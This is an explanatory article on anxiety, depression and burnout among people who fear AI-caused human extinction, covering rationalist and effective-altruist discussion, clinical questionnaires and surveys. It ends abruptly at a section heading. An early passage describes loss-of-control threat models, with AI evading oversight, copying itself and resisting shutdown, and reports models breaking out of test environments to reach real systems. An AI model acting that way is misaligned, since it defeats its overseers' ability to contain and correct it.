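# Mental health among people who fear near-term human extinction from AI, and what community activities can do about it

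## The belief, the communities that hold it and the clinical terms

Some people expect artificial intelligence to kill all or nearly all humans, often within their own lifetimes. Some of them are not very troubled by this, while others sleep badly, lose hope or work until they are exhausted. Since 2022, the communities that take the threat most seriously have talked openly about how to live with it. Researchers have seldom studied these people directly, so most of the evidence on whether therapy, exercise or company might help them comes from other groups, such as people who feared nuclear war and patients with ordinary anxiety or depression.

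Extinction worry is recurrent worry that AI will kill all or nearly all humans, usually within the person's expected lifetime. Someone who believes the danger is real but rarely dwells on it does not have extinction worry.

### What people mean by extinction from AI

The leading AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that experts generally fear two routes from there to catastrophe: people use AI to make something like a biological weapon, or people lose control of the AI itself. In the second case, a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. AI that helps to build stronger AI could bring this about faster than humans can follow. Informed people who worry can point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that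 their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The fear is mostly about later systems, though, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios collected estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

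These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and many give no date. One person's 20% may be the chance that humans will lose control at some point this century, and another's the chance that their children will be dead by 2036. The belief also doesn't determine how people feel. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste interviewed Jonathan Liu, the founder of an AI dating tool, who hoped for a utopia without work but also conceded that AI could kill everybody. People in that crowd use P(doom) as half-joking slang.

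### Who holds the belief and where they meet

The existential-risk community is a loose name for several overlapping groups organised around preventing human extinction. Its professionals are AI safety workers, who include researchers and policy staff at AI companies, universities and non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. AI safety workers also get a salary and friendships from working on the threat.

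Rationalists share an interest in reasoning well. Their main forum is LessWrong, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and they also gather at local meetups and at a winter celebration called Secular Solstice. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them have concluded that preventing extinction is among the best ways to do it. They have their own forum, conferences and university groups. Pause campaigners want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. One of their organisations, PauseAI, began in 2023 and runs protests and lobbying that people can join without a technical background.

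A much larger public knows of the threat from the news. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and notes that the same people go to work and use AI. Giving that answer in a poll is very different from worrying about extinction repeatedly. But people in this wider public who do worry probably have fewer people to talk to about it than LessWrong regulars do.

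### How distress became an open subject

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was partly a joke, but the post's pessimism was serious. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), drew three claims from it: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan; people should aim to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt a mindset of dying with dignity.

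The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, since either change about doubles the odds. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still see a small contribution as worth making. This was the consoling part, and the rest was harder to read, including the advice "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get".

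The post came out within two weeks of impressive new results from several AI labs. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), the LessWrong writer Ruby described heightened concern, people deciding to enter the field, and proposals for coping psychologically with the news. Ruby advised readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid acting rashly. Ladish found the language of dignity demotivating and depressing, and preferred "playing to your outs", a card players' term for watching for the few draws that could still win the game.

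Later that month, Scammell and DivineMango gathered the replies into a list of resources, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022), which they expanded in April 2023. The writers on the list disagree about how far feelings should follow probabilities. TurnTrout argued that a bleak forecast doesn't oblige anyone to be glum, while Yudkowsky had argued in an older essay that sadness about terrible things is rational. Duncan Sabien proposed judging yourself by whether you did your best, not by the outcome. Gretta Duleba's companion piece, *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), is for people who are "pretty freaked out" and emphasizes presence and acceptance. Valentine argued that much of LessWrong's talk about AI risk is an addictive way of covering bodily and emotional pain with intense thought, and that some readers should stop.

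If Valentine is even partly right, a community that gathers to discuss the threat may be worsening the distress it hopes to relieve. Scammell and DivineMango warned that such conversations can make existing mental health conditions worse, and that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. Most of the essays they listed draw on the writers' own experience, so they are better evidence of what people felt than of what works. The list also includes a reading from C. S. Lewis's essay on living in an atomic age, given at the Bay Area Secular Solstice in December 2022. In the essay, Lewis hoped that the bomb would "find us doing sensible and human things", such as playing tennis and having a pint with friends.

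Until 2026, mostly insiders discussed the risk of human extinction from AI. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), though nobody knows how many people read it or were frightened by it. Colleagues backed Coxon in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more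 concerned.

Coxon then told the BBC that people still at the company were frightened and that some were thinking of buying rural property (*AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, The News International, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly dismissed the warnings outright, and Clement Delangue of the AI company Hugging Face compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air conditioning technician about climate change. Some critics suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, weeks before it sold shares to the public.

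The warnings reached people who had never visited LessWrong. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a mother of three who had studied AI's effects on jobs, read them on her phone just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye at school, and stopped in the street. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that by October a Silicon Valley therapist was saying that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day.

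### Other kinds of trouble with AI

Some people who talk to a therapist about AI fear something other than extinction. Researchers use the term AI anxiety for any kind of fear or stress about AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) sorts it into five categories, including catastrophic fear about the future and fear of losing a job or role. A translator who expects to lose her work to AI would survive the loss and can save, retrain or organise, whereas a person who fears extinction has no comparable way to prepare. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a common questionnaire, has four parts, on learning, job displacement, the social risks of relying on AI, and human-like machines. None is specifically about extinction, so someone who has never thought about extinction could still score high.

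Harm from using chatbots is also a separate matter. O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*, reported that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his death, and testified to Congress in September 2025. The alleged cause in such a case is what the chatbot said, and the user may have no view about the future of humanity. One person can have both problems, for instance someone who asks a chatbot every night whether the world is about to end.

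### Worry, illness, grief and burnout

Worry is repeated thought about what may go wrong, and losing sleep over a danger is not by itself an illness. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping because he was thinking about the future, particularly about an AI designing a lethal pathogen. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* quotes the remark from a New York Times column.

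A clinical disorder is a pattern of symptoms severe and lasting enough to meet diagnostic criteria. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires excessive worry about a number of things, on more days than not for at least six months, which the person finds hard to control. Adults must also have at least three of six symptoms (restlessness, tiredness, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep), along with marked distress or trouble functioning. A hypothetical campaigner might well qualify if she has worried about AI, her health and her rent on most days for more than six months, cannot stop, sleeps badly, struggles to concentrate, snaps at friends and has dropped out of a course. Somebody who worries only about AI fits the criteria less well. It is also hard to judge whether worry about AI is "excessive" when experts' estimates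 of the danger range from almost nothing to 99.99%, so a clinician may learn more from how the worry affects a person's sleep, work and relationships.

Low mood means sadness, hopelessness or loss of interest, whether or not it amounts to an illness. Ladish's reaction to the language of dignity is a mild example. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms nearly every day for two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. A hypothetical safety researcher who has felt hopeless for a month, no longer enjoys climbing or seeing friends, sleeps until noon, cannot concentrate and feels worthless would probably meet that standard, and he would need treatment whatever his P(doom).

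People can grieve for something they have not yet lost. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby wrote of the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting everyone you value to be destroyed within a decade or two. Psychiatrists recognise prolonged grief disorder, but it applies only after the death of someone close, so it does not cover grief over an expected loss.

Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged strain at work. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The typical case in these communities is a researcher who gives up rest and pleasure because time seems short. Anna Salamon, in an essay on the 2023 list, described this as borrowing from the future and argued that, for most people, AI is not the sort of emergency in which burning out now does any good. A lighter workload may help a lot with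 burnout but very little with fear that continues outside work.

### Two questionnaires

Studies of anxiety and depression often use two short questionnaires about the previous two weeks. The GAD-7 has seven items on anxiety, and the PHQ-9 has nine on depression. Each item is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the maximum total is 21 on the GAD-7 and 27 on the PHQ-9.

| Usual label | GAD-7 (anxiety) | PHQ-9 (depression) |
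|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | no such band | 15–19 |
| Severe | 15–21 | 20–27 |

The usual cut-off on both is 10. A person who scores 10 or more may have a disorder and should have a proper assessment. The score is not a diagnosis, because some people who reach the cut-off have no disorder and some who score below it do. One PHQ-9 item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a clinician should follow up any answer other than "not at all", even if the total score is low.

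The last item on the GAD-7 is about feeling afraid as if something awful might happen. A person who expects human extinction could score 3 on it because of that belief. Those 3 points alone cannot reach the cutoff of 10, but they could raise a score of 8 to 11.

### What each kind of study can show

Jo cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which people with more stress from technology tended to be more anxious. This stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety scores. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it measured everything once, so it cannot show whether the stress made people anxious, anxiety made technology more stressful, or something else, such as an insecure job, caused both.

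In a cohort study, researchers follow the same people over time. If they recorded P(doom) and GAD-7 scores in January and again in July, they could see whether a rise in one tended to come before a rise in the other. Outside causes could still explain such a pattern, since people who read alarming news every day may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

A randomised trial deals with that problem by using chance to assign people to groups. Researchers might assign half of a group of volunteers to weekly hikes and half to a waiting list. The two halves then differ at the start only by luck, so a large enough gap at the end is probably due to the hikes or to something that came with them, such as company. Researchers often report the gap as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how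 widely individual scores spread. If the hikers finish with an average PHQ-9 score of 7, the others with 9, and the standard deviation is 5, the standardised mean difference is 0.4. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A trial is strong evidence about people like its volunteers. If they were retired adults with depression and no opinion about AI, applying the result to a frightened safety researcher would need further argument.

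A case report describes one patient or a handful. It can show, for example, that a person sought treatment for extinction worry and later felt better, but not how common such patients are or whether the treatment caused the improvement.

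## How expecting extinction and feeling distress may cause each other

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may sleep badly for several reasons. The most obvious is that the expectation keeps them awake. They may also have been anxious long before they heard about AI, and then become anxious about AI in particular. Loneliness or a tendency to worry may have led to both the belief and the poor sleep. Or they may have a demanding job that would disrupt their sleep whatever they believed.

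More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, and the strongest one affects what kind of help is useful. For example, therapy for childhood trauma may not help someone whose distress comes mainly from a job that demands work late at night. The evidence for each explanation comes mostly from general psychology and from what members of the existential-risk community report about themselves.

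### The belief causes the distress

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued in the 1980s that stress depends on two judgements, or appraisals: whether something a person cares about is at stake, and whether they can do anything about it. Stress is worst when the stakes look high and the person sees little way to cope. Extinction from AI is close to the worst case on both counts. A father who has just been persuaded by the arguments thinks his children may die, and he cannot move them somewhere safe.

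Appraisal also helps explain why two people with the same P(doom) can feel quite different. A safety researcher who thinks her project might help may be less frightened than the father, because she has something to do about the threat. But she may also feel responsible in a way he doesn't, and guilty whenever she stops working.

Some people also find it much harder than others to bear not knowing what will happen. Psychologists call this intolerance of uncertainty, and people with generalised anxiety disorder tend to have a lot of it. A patient waiting for a biopsy result usually gets an answer within weeks, but nobody can tell a person worried about extinction whether it will happen. Experts disagree widely, and only the catastrophe itself or many decades without one would settle the question. People who struggle with uncertainty may therefore read forecast after forecast without feeling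 any calmer. Some might even find a P(doom) of 20% harder to live with than one of 95%, though this is a guess.

Fear of death probably adds to the distress. People often take comfort in the thought that their children, friends or work will outlast them, and someone who expects extinction loses that comfort.

These mechanisms explain why fear starts, but most fears fade with time and familiarity. Extinction worry may persist partly because people use safety behaviours, which are acts that ease fear briefly but keep it going in the long run. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. A friend of his flies regularly but is still extremely afraid of flying. Repeated exposure to a feared thing generally makes people less afraid of it, but the friend hasn't improved because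 he constantly checks the weather reports before a flight and flies only if the weather is perfect. Otherwise, he cancels or travels another way. He therefore learns from each safe landing that flying is safe if he checks the weather obsessively and it is perfect, not that flying is safe in general.

Constant checking of AI news may work the same way. A person feels afraid late one evening, opens X, finds no sign that a catastrophe has begun, and feels a little better. The relief makes them more likely to check again the next day, and they never find out that they could have got through the evening without checking. Often they also see something alarming and feel worse. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, people who check find no new danger and are only reminded of one they already knew about.

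His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised the objection that flying is safe and existential risks are not. Her own answer was that tracking every update doesn't make anyone safer, and Greenberg agreed. This seems right for most people. But while a nervous flyer can learn that his fear was exaggerated, someone who fears extinction can't learn that AI is harmless by skipping the news, only that an evening of not knowing is bearable. People who work on AI policy do need some of the news, and Greenberg suggests they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest.

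There is some first-hand evidence that changes in belief affect mood. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. His own expected date kept getting closer from 2020 to 2024. In a comment on Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), he wrote that it had since moved later by about a year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". His relief is consistent with the belief having caused some of his distress, but this is one man's recollection, and other things in his life presumably changed as well.

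### Earlier anxiety makes the belief attractive

Distress could also come first and lead someone to expect extinction. One LessWrong reader described two friends who seemed caught in a spiral of fear about the environment. In the reader's account, such a person first notices that they feel anxious although their life is going fairly well. They could talk to a friend or see a doctor, but instead they conclude that they feel bad because humanity is destroying the world. The environmental problem is real but isn't the cause of their anxiety. Blaming it is more flattering, though, and from then on every alarming headline seems to confirm the explanation.

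A belief in doom can have other attractions. Greenberg pointed out that people like to feel they have special knowledge about the fate of the world, and that this feeling can give them a purpose and a community. Nate Showell, another commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, thought the belief appeals to many people as an excuse to avoid everyday problems, since overdue bills and dirty dishes hardly matter if the world is about to end. It also lets them feel brave for facing the end of the world while they avoid those problems.

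The most elaborate argument of this kind comes from Valentine, who in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning skills. He has written that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug. In "Here's the exit", posted on LessWrong in November 2022, he generalised from that experience. With what he added in the comments, the argument goes roughly like this:

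1. Some people carry an old emotional pain that they find intolerable, and they have learned to distract themselves from it.
2. Intense thought about a terrible threat is a good distraction. It also gives the pain an apparent cause, so whenever they notice the pain they take it to be about AI.
3. The distraction leaves the pain where it was, so they keep needing more, much as an alcoholic keeps needing a drink.
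4. A sign of this is that their bodies are in a state of emergency over a danger that doesn't require action within minutes.
5. Whatever they do about AI in this state is at least partly a way of avoiding the pain, and they cannot tell from the inside which part.
6. They should therefore face this particular pain before they try to work on AI risk.

Some readers recognised themselves in the post. Others replied that they experienced nothing of the kind and still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Several complained that Valentine had wrongly assumed everyone's mind worked like his. Even people who found the post useful objected to the last step. They argued that most good work in history was probably done by people who were still sorting out their emotions, and that believing "I must heal first" can paralyse a person as much as believing "I must save the world first".

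The fourth step is probably weaker than it looks. Someone waiting for a cancer operation may lie awake with a pounding heart for weeks, even though there is nothing they need to do in the next few minutes. The alarm is useless and probably harmful, but the patient hasn't misunderstood the situation.

In the 2025 post Valentine was more cautious, and he focused on the group rather than on individuals. His parents had heard repeated predictions that the world would end, including that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that the world would end with the Mayan calendar in 2012. His father thought that people were projecting their fear of their own deaths onto the world. Valentine suspected that the fear came from earlier pain, such as the distress of an infant whom nobody held. An infant can get held only by crying, and he proposed that an adult with this kind of buried pain may "cry"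 by describing how horrifying the world is. Other people with the same pain agree, which feels a bit like being comforted. But nobody has been comforted, so the next description has to be worse.

The dangers that such people name may be real, which makes the pattern hard to interrupt, because they answer questions about their feelings by talking about the danger. Valentine therefore expected the alarm to keep rising whatever happened, like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to climb in pitch forever. He asked LessWrong to stop and reconsider in January 2028 if the situation still felt basically as it had in mid-2025. He also allowed that perhaps nothing like this was going on, and in the comments he guessed that people had exaggerated the doom but not made it up.

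Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, objected that the date was a poor test. He said most people he knew with short timelines (those who expect very powerful AI soon) thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Valentine conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting. Valentine's condition may never be met anyway, because AI has already changed a great deal since mid-2025.

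Other replies offered counterexamples. One commenter claimed to be gloomier and more traumatised than most people on LessWrong but expected powerful AI much later than they did. Another had a lifelong anxiety disorder and wasn't very worried about AI. Valentine answered that most traumatised people don't become alcoholics either, and that a fixation on doom may require a particular kind of trauma, along with particular habits and opportunities. That is a fair reply to two anecdotes, but it makes his theory harder to test, because an anxious person who ignores AI no longer counts against it.

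Another commenter proposed checking what people choose to talk about. This commenter thought that forecasts of when AI will arrive have a stronger emotional pull than technical research on how AI systems work inside, but matter less to strategy. A group that talks about dates far more than strategy requires would therefore fit Valentine's expectations, and the commenter's impression was that most people involved in AI safety do this. But people deciding whether to have children or go back to university have a good practical reason to care about dates, so the test would need to allow for that.

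### Where a fear comes from and whether it is correct

Even if Valentine is right about many of the people who fear AI, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. One commenter remarked that the danger of building a superintelligence without reliable control over it does not depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton was held as a baby. Several commenters accused Valentine of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong.

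Valentine accepted that the danger could be real, but argued that people who are already terrified will find arguments for doom compelling whether or not the arguments are good, so finding an argument compelling cannot show that terror isn't distorting their judgement. Another commenter replied that what ultimately matters is still whether there is danger. Terror makes some of the evidence harder to interpret, but discounting that evidence leaves a person uncertain rather than showing that they are safe.

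The origin of a fear affects how much weight to give the fear as evidence. If a friend is frightened of everything, her fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but you can still assess her arguments without knowing why she is afraid. The same goes for calm people, some of whom may be calm because they own shares in an AI company or dislike imagining big changes.

### Something else causes both

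Greenberg describes himself as a born worrier, with a mind that looks for things that could go wrong. A person like that may take warnings about AI more seriously than most people do and may also lie awake over money, health and a friend who hasn't texted back. In such a person, the same habit of mind leads to both the belief about AI and the worry that keeps them awake, without one causing the other.

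Isolation could also lead to both distress and a high P(doom). For example, a student who is low after a year of loneliness might start going to a rationalist meetup for company and pick up a high P(doom) from his new friends. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested a version of this as an alternative explanation to trauma. In this version, rationalists miss having a hopeful vision they share with other people, and worrying together about short timelines gives them some sense of one.

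The same commenter noted that people who believe unusual things and work on unusual problems have less in common with everyone else. In that case, the belief leads to loneliness, which then leads to low mood. A survey finding that believers are lonelier than other people would fit either explanation equally well.

### The job does most of the harm

A person who becomes convinced of the danger may take a job in AI safety. The job may involve long hours, short contracts and research that often leads nowhere, which would wear most people out. If the person burns out, they and their friends may blame the prospect of extinction rather than an ordinary cause such as bad management, because extinction is the more striking explanation.

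One commenter on Valentine's post, who had worked hard on such projects since about 2015, expected to work about as hard if powerful AI came five years sooner or fifteen years later. The commenter attributed past spells of depression and burnout less to timelines than to the immediate working environment or "internal psychological mistakes". A small survey that Greenberg described to 80,000 Hours is consistent with this, since more respondents reported trouble switching off from work than anxiety about it.

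The effects of the job are hard to separate from those of the belief, though. Another commenter argued that people burn out when effort stops bringing rewards they can feel, and not simply from long hours. Valentine thought people were likely to burn out if they were told that a problem is desperately urgent while nothing they did seemed to affect it. Someone who thinks that everyone's life depends on their work may never feel they have done enough for one day, and that feeling comes from the belief, even if the exhaustion comes from the hours. Job strain also can't explain much about frightened people who don't work in the field, such as a parent who reads the news.

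### People who expect extinction without much distress

A high P(doom) doesn't seem to reliably make people miserable. The essay *feelings about the end of the world*, written for effective altruists who see a real chance that humanity will be wiped out within a decade or two, says they "feel very different ways" about it. One commenter who found doom before 2030 quite plausible was naturally inclined to relax, and became stressed mainly when OpenAI did something attention-grabbing.

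The best-known example is Yudkowsky, who wrote the "Death With Dignity" post. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, from late 2025, is his answer to the journalists and readers who keep asking how he copes. It gives three methods. First, as a fiction writer, he considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and he chooses not to be one. Second, he tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself, because his feelings matter little to him compared with what happens to the planet. Third, he simply decides to stay sane, which in practice means not rehearsing the thought that he will fall apart. He thinks people who expect to react badly to stress are more likely to do so.

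He doubted that many others could copy any of this, hence the title. He also allowed that if someone is behaving strangely because of a shortage of a neurotransmitter, medication may well work better than clear thinking. Otherwise, he wrote, "Doing crazy things because the world is ending is a skill issue." He meant that the problem may be solvable, not that people should be ashamed of it.

Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the post, found Yudkowsky's advice against melodrama helpful. Kaj Sotala thought it overlooked people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world. They may behave calmly and still have no idea what to do with their lives once they expect the world to end. Another reader hadn't been dramatic about anything, but he slept badly while he was reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, at bedtime. He didn't connect the book with his poor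 sleep until his girlfriend suggested it, and he slept well again after he stopped reading it.

That reader's experience shows why Yudkowsky's example is limited evidence. The post is mostly about behaviour, and a person can behave sensibly while feeling awful. Yudkowsky has also had decades to get used to the idea, and people who couldn't bear it may have stopped writing about AI long ago. Still, his case and others like it make it unlikely that the belief alone is enough to cause severe distress. It could nevertheless be an important cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it.

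Distress can also fade while a person remains committed to preventing extinction. In *sam's shortform*, the LessWrong user sam described becoming increasingly anxious about extinction over about a year from March 2023. He later reported that he was no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about things like talking to people and preparing presentations. He was still encouraging others to help prevent extinction.

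### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen when one thing in a person's life changes.

| Main cause of the distress | P(doom) falls | Treatment relieves the person's anxiety | The person leaves a job in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief | Mood improves | P(doom) stays about the same | Mood changes little, unless the person also hears less about AI |
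| Earlier anxiety or trauma | Relief is brief, and another fear takes over | P(doom) falls too, or the subject loses its grip | Mood changes little |
| Temperament or isolation | Mood stays about the same | P(doom) stays about the same | Mood changes little, unless the person becomes more or less isolated |
| The job | Mood stays about the same | P(doom) stays about the same, and the strain soon returns if the job continues | Mood improves |

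A cohort study could test several of these predictions. Researchers might recruit a few thousand students, including many who are about to take an introductory course on AI safety, and follow them for some years. Every month the students would report their P(doom), the date by which they expect a catastrophe, their GAD-7 and PHQ-9 scores, their loneliness, their working hours and how often they check AI news. If the students who were persuaded by the arguments had already been more anxious than the others before hearing them, that would be evidence that earlier anxiety contributes to the belief. If their scores were ordinary at first and rose only after their P(doom) did, that would be evidence that the belief causes distress. Comparing each student's answers across months would also rule out fixed differences in temperament as an explanation. Finnish researchers did a similar study of teenagers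 who feared nuclear war.

To judge the effect of the job, the study would also need people in equally demanding work unrelated to extinction, such as junior doctors or campaigners against malaria. If they were just as exhausted as AI safety workers with the same hours and job security, then expecting extinction would probably not be adding much to the AI safety workers' exhaustion.

A frightening announcement from an AI company might raise both P(doom) and anxiety in the same week. Even a good cohort study could not then show whether one had raised the other. Experiments would help. Trying to convince randomly chosen people that they are about to die would be wrong, but researchers could ask half of a group of worried volunteers to check AI news only once a week for two months while the other half carried on as usual. If anxiety fell in the group that checked weekly but P(doom) did not, constant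 checking was probably sustaining their anxiety.

Testing whether earlier anxiety leads people to expect extinction needs a different trial. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested checking whether believers who take up a practice for their mental or physical health feel better and become more likely to stop believing. A stronger test would randomly assign believers to receive anxiety treatment now or in six months, and measure P(doom) as well as mood. Improved mood alone would not show what caused the distress, because treatment can relieve distress whatever its cause. If P(doom) also fell, Valentine would probably be right about some of those people, but the trial would not show whether their old or new estimate was more accurate.

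## Surveys of the public and of people who work on AI risk

Several surveys cover whether the public expects the world to end or fears what AI will do. Others cover how people who work on extinction and similar problems are coping. These surveys show fairly well how common the belief is and roughly how common distress is in the field. They show very little about how often belief and distress occur together, because the same people were rarely asked about both.

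### People who expect the world to end

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues published *End of world beliefs are common* in March 2026. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults in mid-2025. Nearly a third of those adults agreed that the world would end within their lifetime.

Many of them were not thinking of AI, or even of extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that by "the end" some people mean the death of all humans, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some mean a comet destroying the Earth. Religion also made a large difference. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, and the non-religious group felt the end was further away than the religious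 groups did. Rationalists and effective altruists are mostly not religious, so the third of Americans in this survey probably have little in common with the typical LessWrong reader who has a high P(doom).

The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief:

- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human causation, or whether people will bring it about
- divine causation, or whether a god or another supernatural force will
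- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over what happens
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Someone who fears extinction from AI would presumably score high on closeness and human causation, and low on divine causation and valence. Scores on personal control would vary more, since a safety researcher may feel some control and a frightened parent may feel none.

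After the questionnaire, each participant read about one of five types of global risk, chosen at random. One type covered threats such as nuclear war, and another covered technological threats such as unregulated AI. According to Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), participants then rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. Those who thought the end of the world was close rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, while those who thought a divine force would cause it were less willing to support them. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe participants rated the risks.

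Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime also fear these risks more than others do. But a person can rate nuclear war as frightening on a questionnaire and rarely think about it otherwise. The study measured views about risks but not symptoms of anxiety or depression, so it can't show whether believers have worse mental health. The researchers did measure neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions easily, but only to check that it didn't explain the link between people's beliefs and their views about risk.

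People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of risk. Billet suggested that someone who expects a utopia afterwards, and who feels they have a part to play, can tolerate threats that other people find distressing. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no utopia to look forward to, but those who work or campaign against the danger may still feel they have a part to play.

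UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that older people generally held weaker end-of-world beliefs, except among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. The survey was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether people lose these beliefs as they get older or whether today's young adults will keep them.

### What people think about AI in particular

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked about AI more directly in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study. In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 American residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions, and the rest answered right away. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will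 take over the world".

People who scored higher on neuroticism or loneliness tended to have less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Sociable people with high self-esteem tended to have more favourable views, as did people who were comfortable with technology. These results are roughly what you'd expect if temperament or isolation contributes to fear of AI, but the survey was cross-sectional and several other explanations fit too. People can also view AI unfavourably without fearing extinction.

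Most people in that survey disagreed, whereas 53% of American adults in the YouGov poll of October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked different questions, and a person can think a disaster is somewhat likely and not worry about it. Some people may also have changed their minds, since AI improved a lot in the more than two years between the surveys. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of a rise in fear. Both surveys were also done before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and answers today could be quite different.

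People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk are a more concerned group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after a public event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the risk was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Before the event, 57% of them put the risk at 40% or higher. The 25 people from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64.

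These attendees gave much higher estimates than many experts do, but they weren't very sure of them. Their average confidence was 2.72 on a scale from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (completely confident). Someone who answers "about 50%" with that little confidence may only mean that they don't know.

This event seems to have raised people's estimates on a known date, so a similar event would be a good opportunity to study distress. Organisers could send the GAD-7, which asks about the previous two weeks, to everyone who signed up shortly before the event and again three weeks after it, so that the two periods wouldn't overlap. If there were more applicants than seats and organisers chose attendees by lottery, the applicants who missed out would make a good comparison group.

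### Why the belief may not trouble people from day to day

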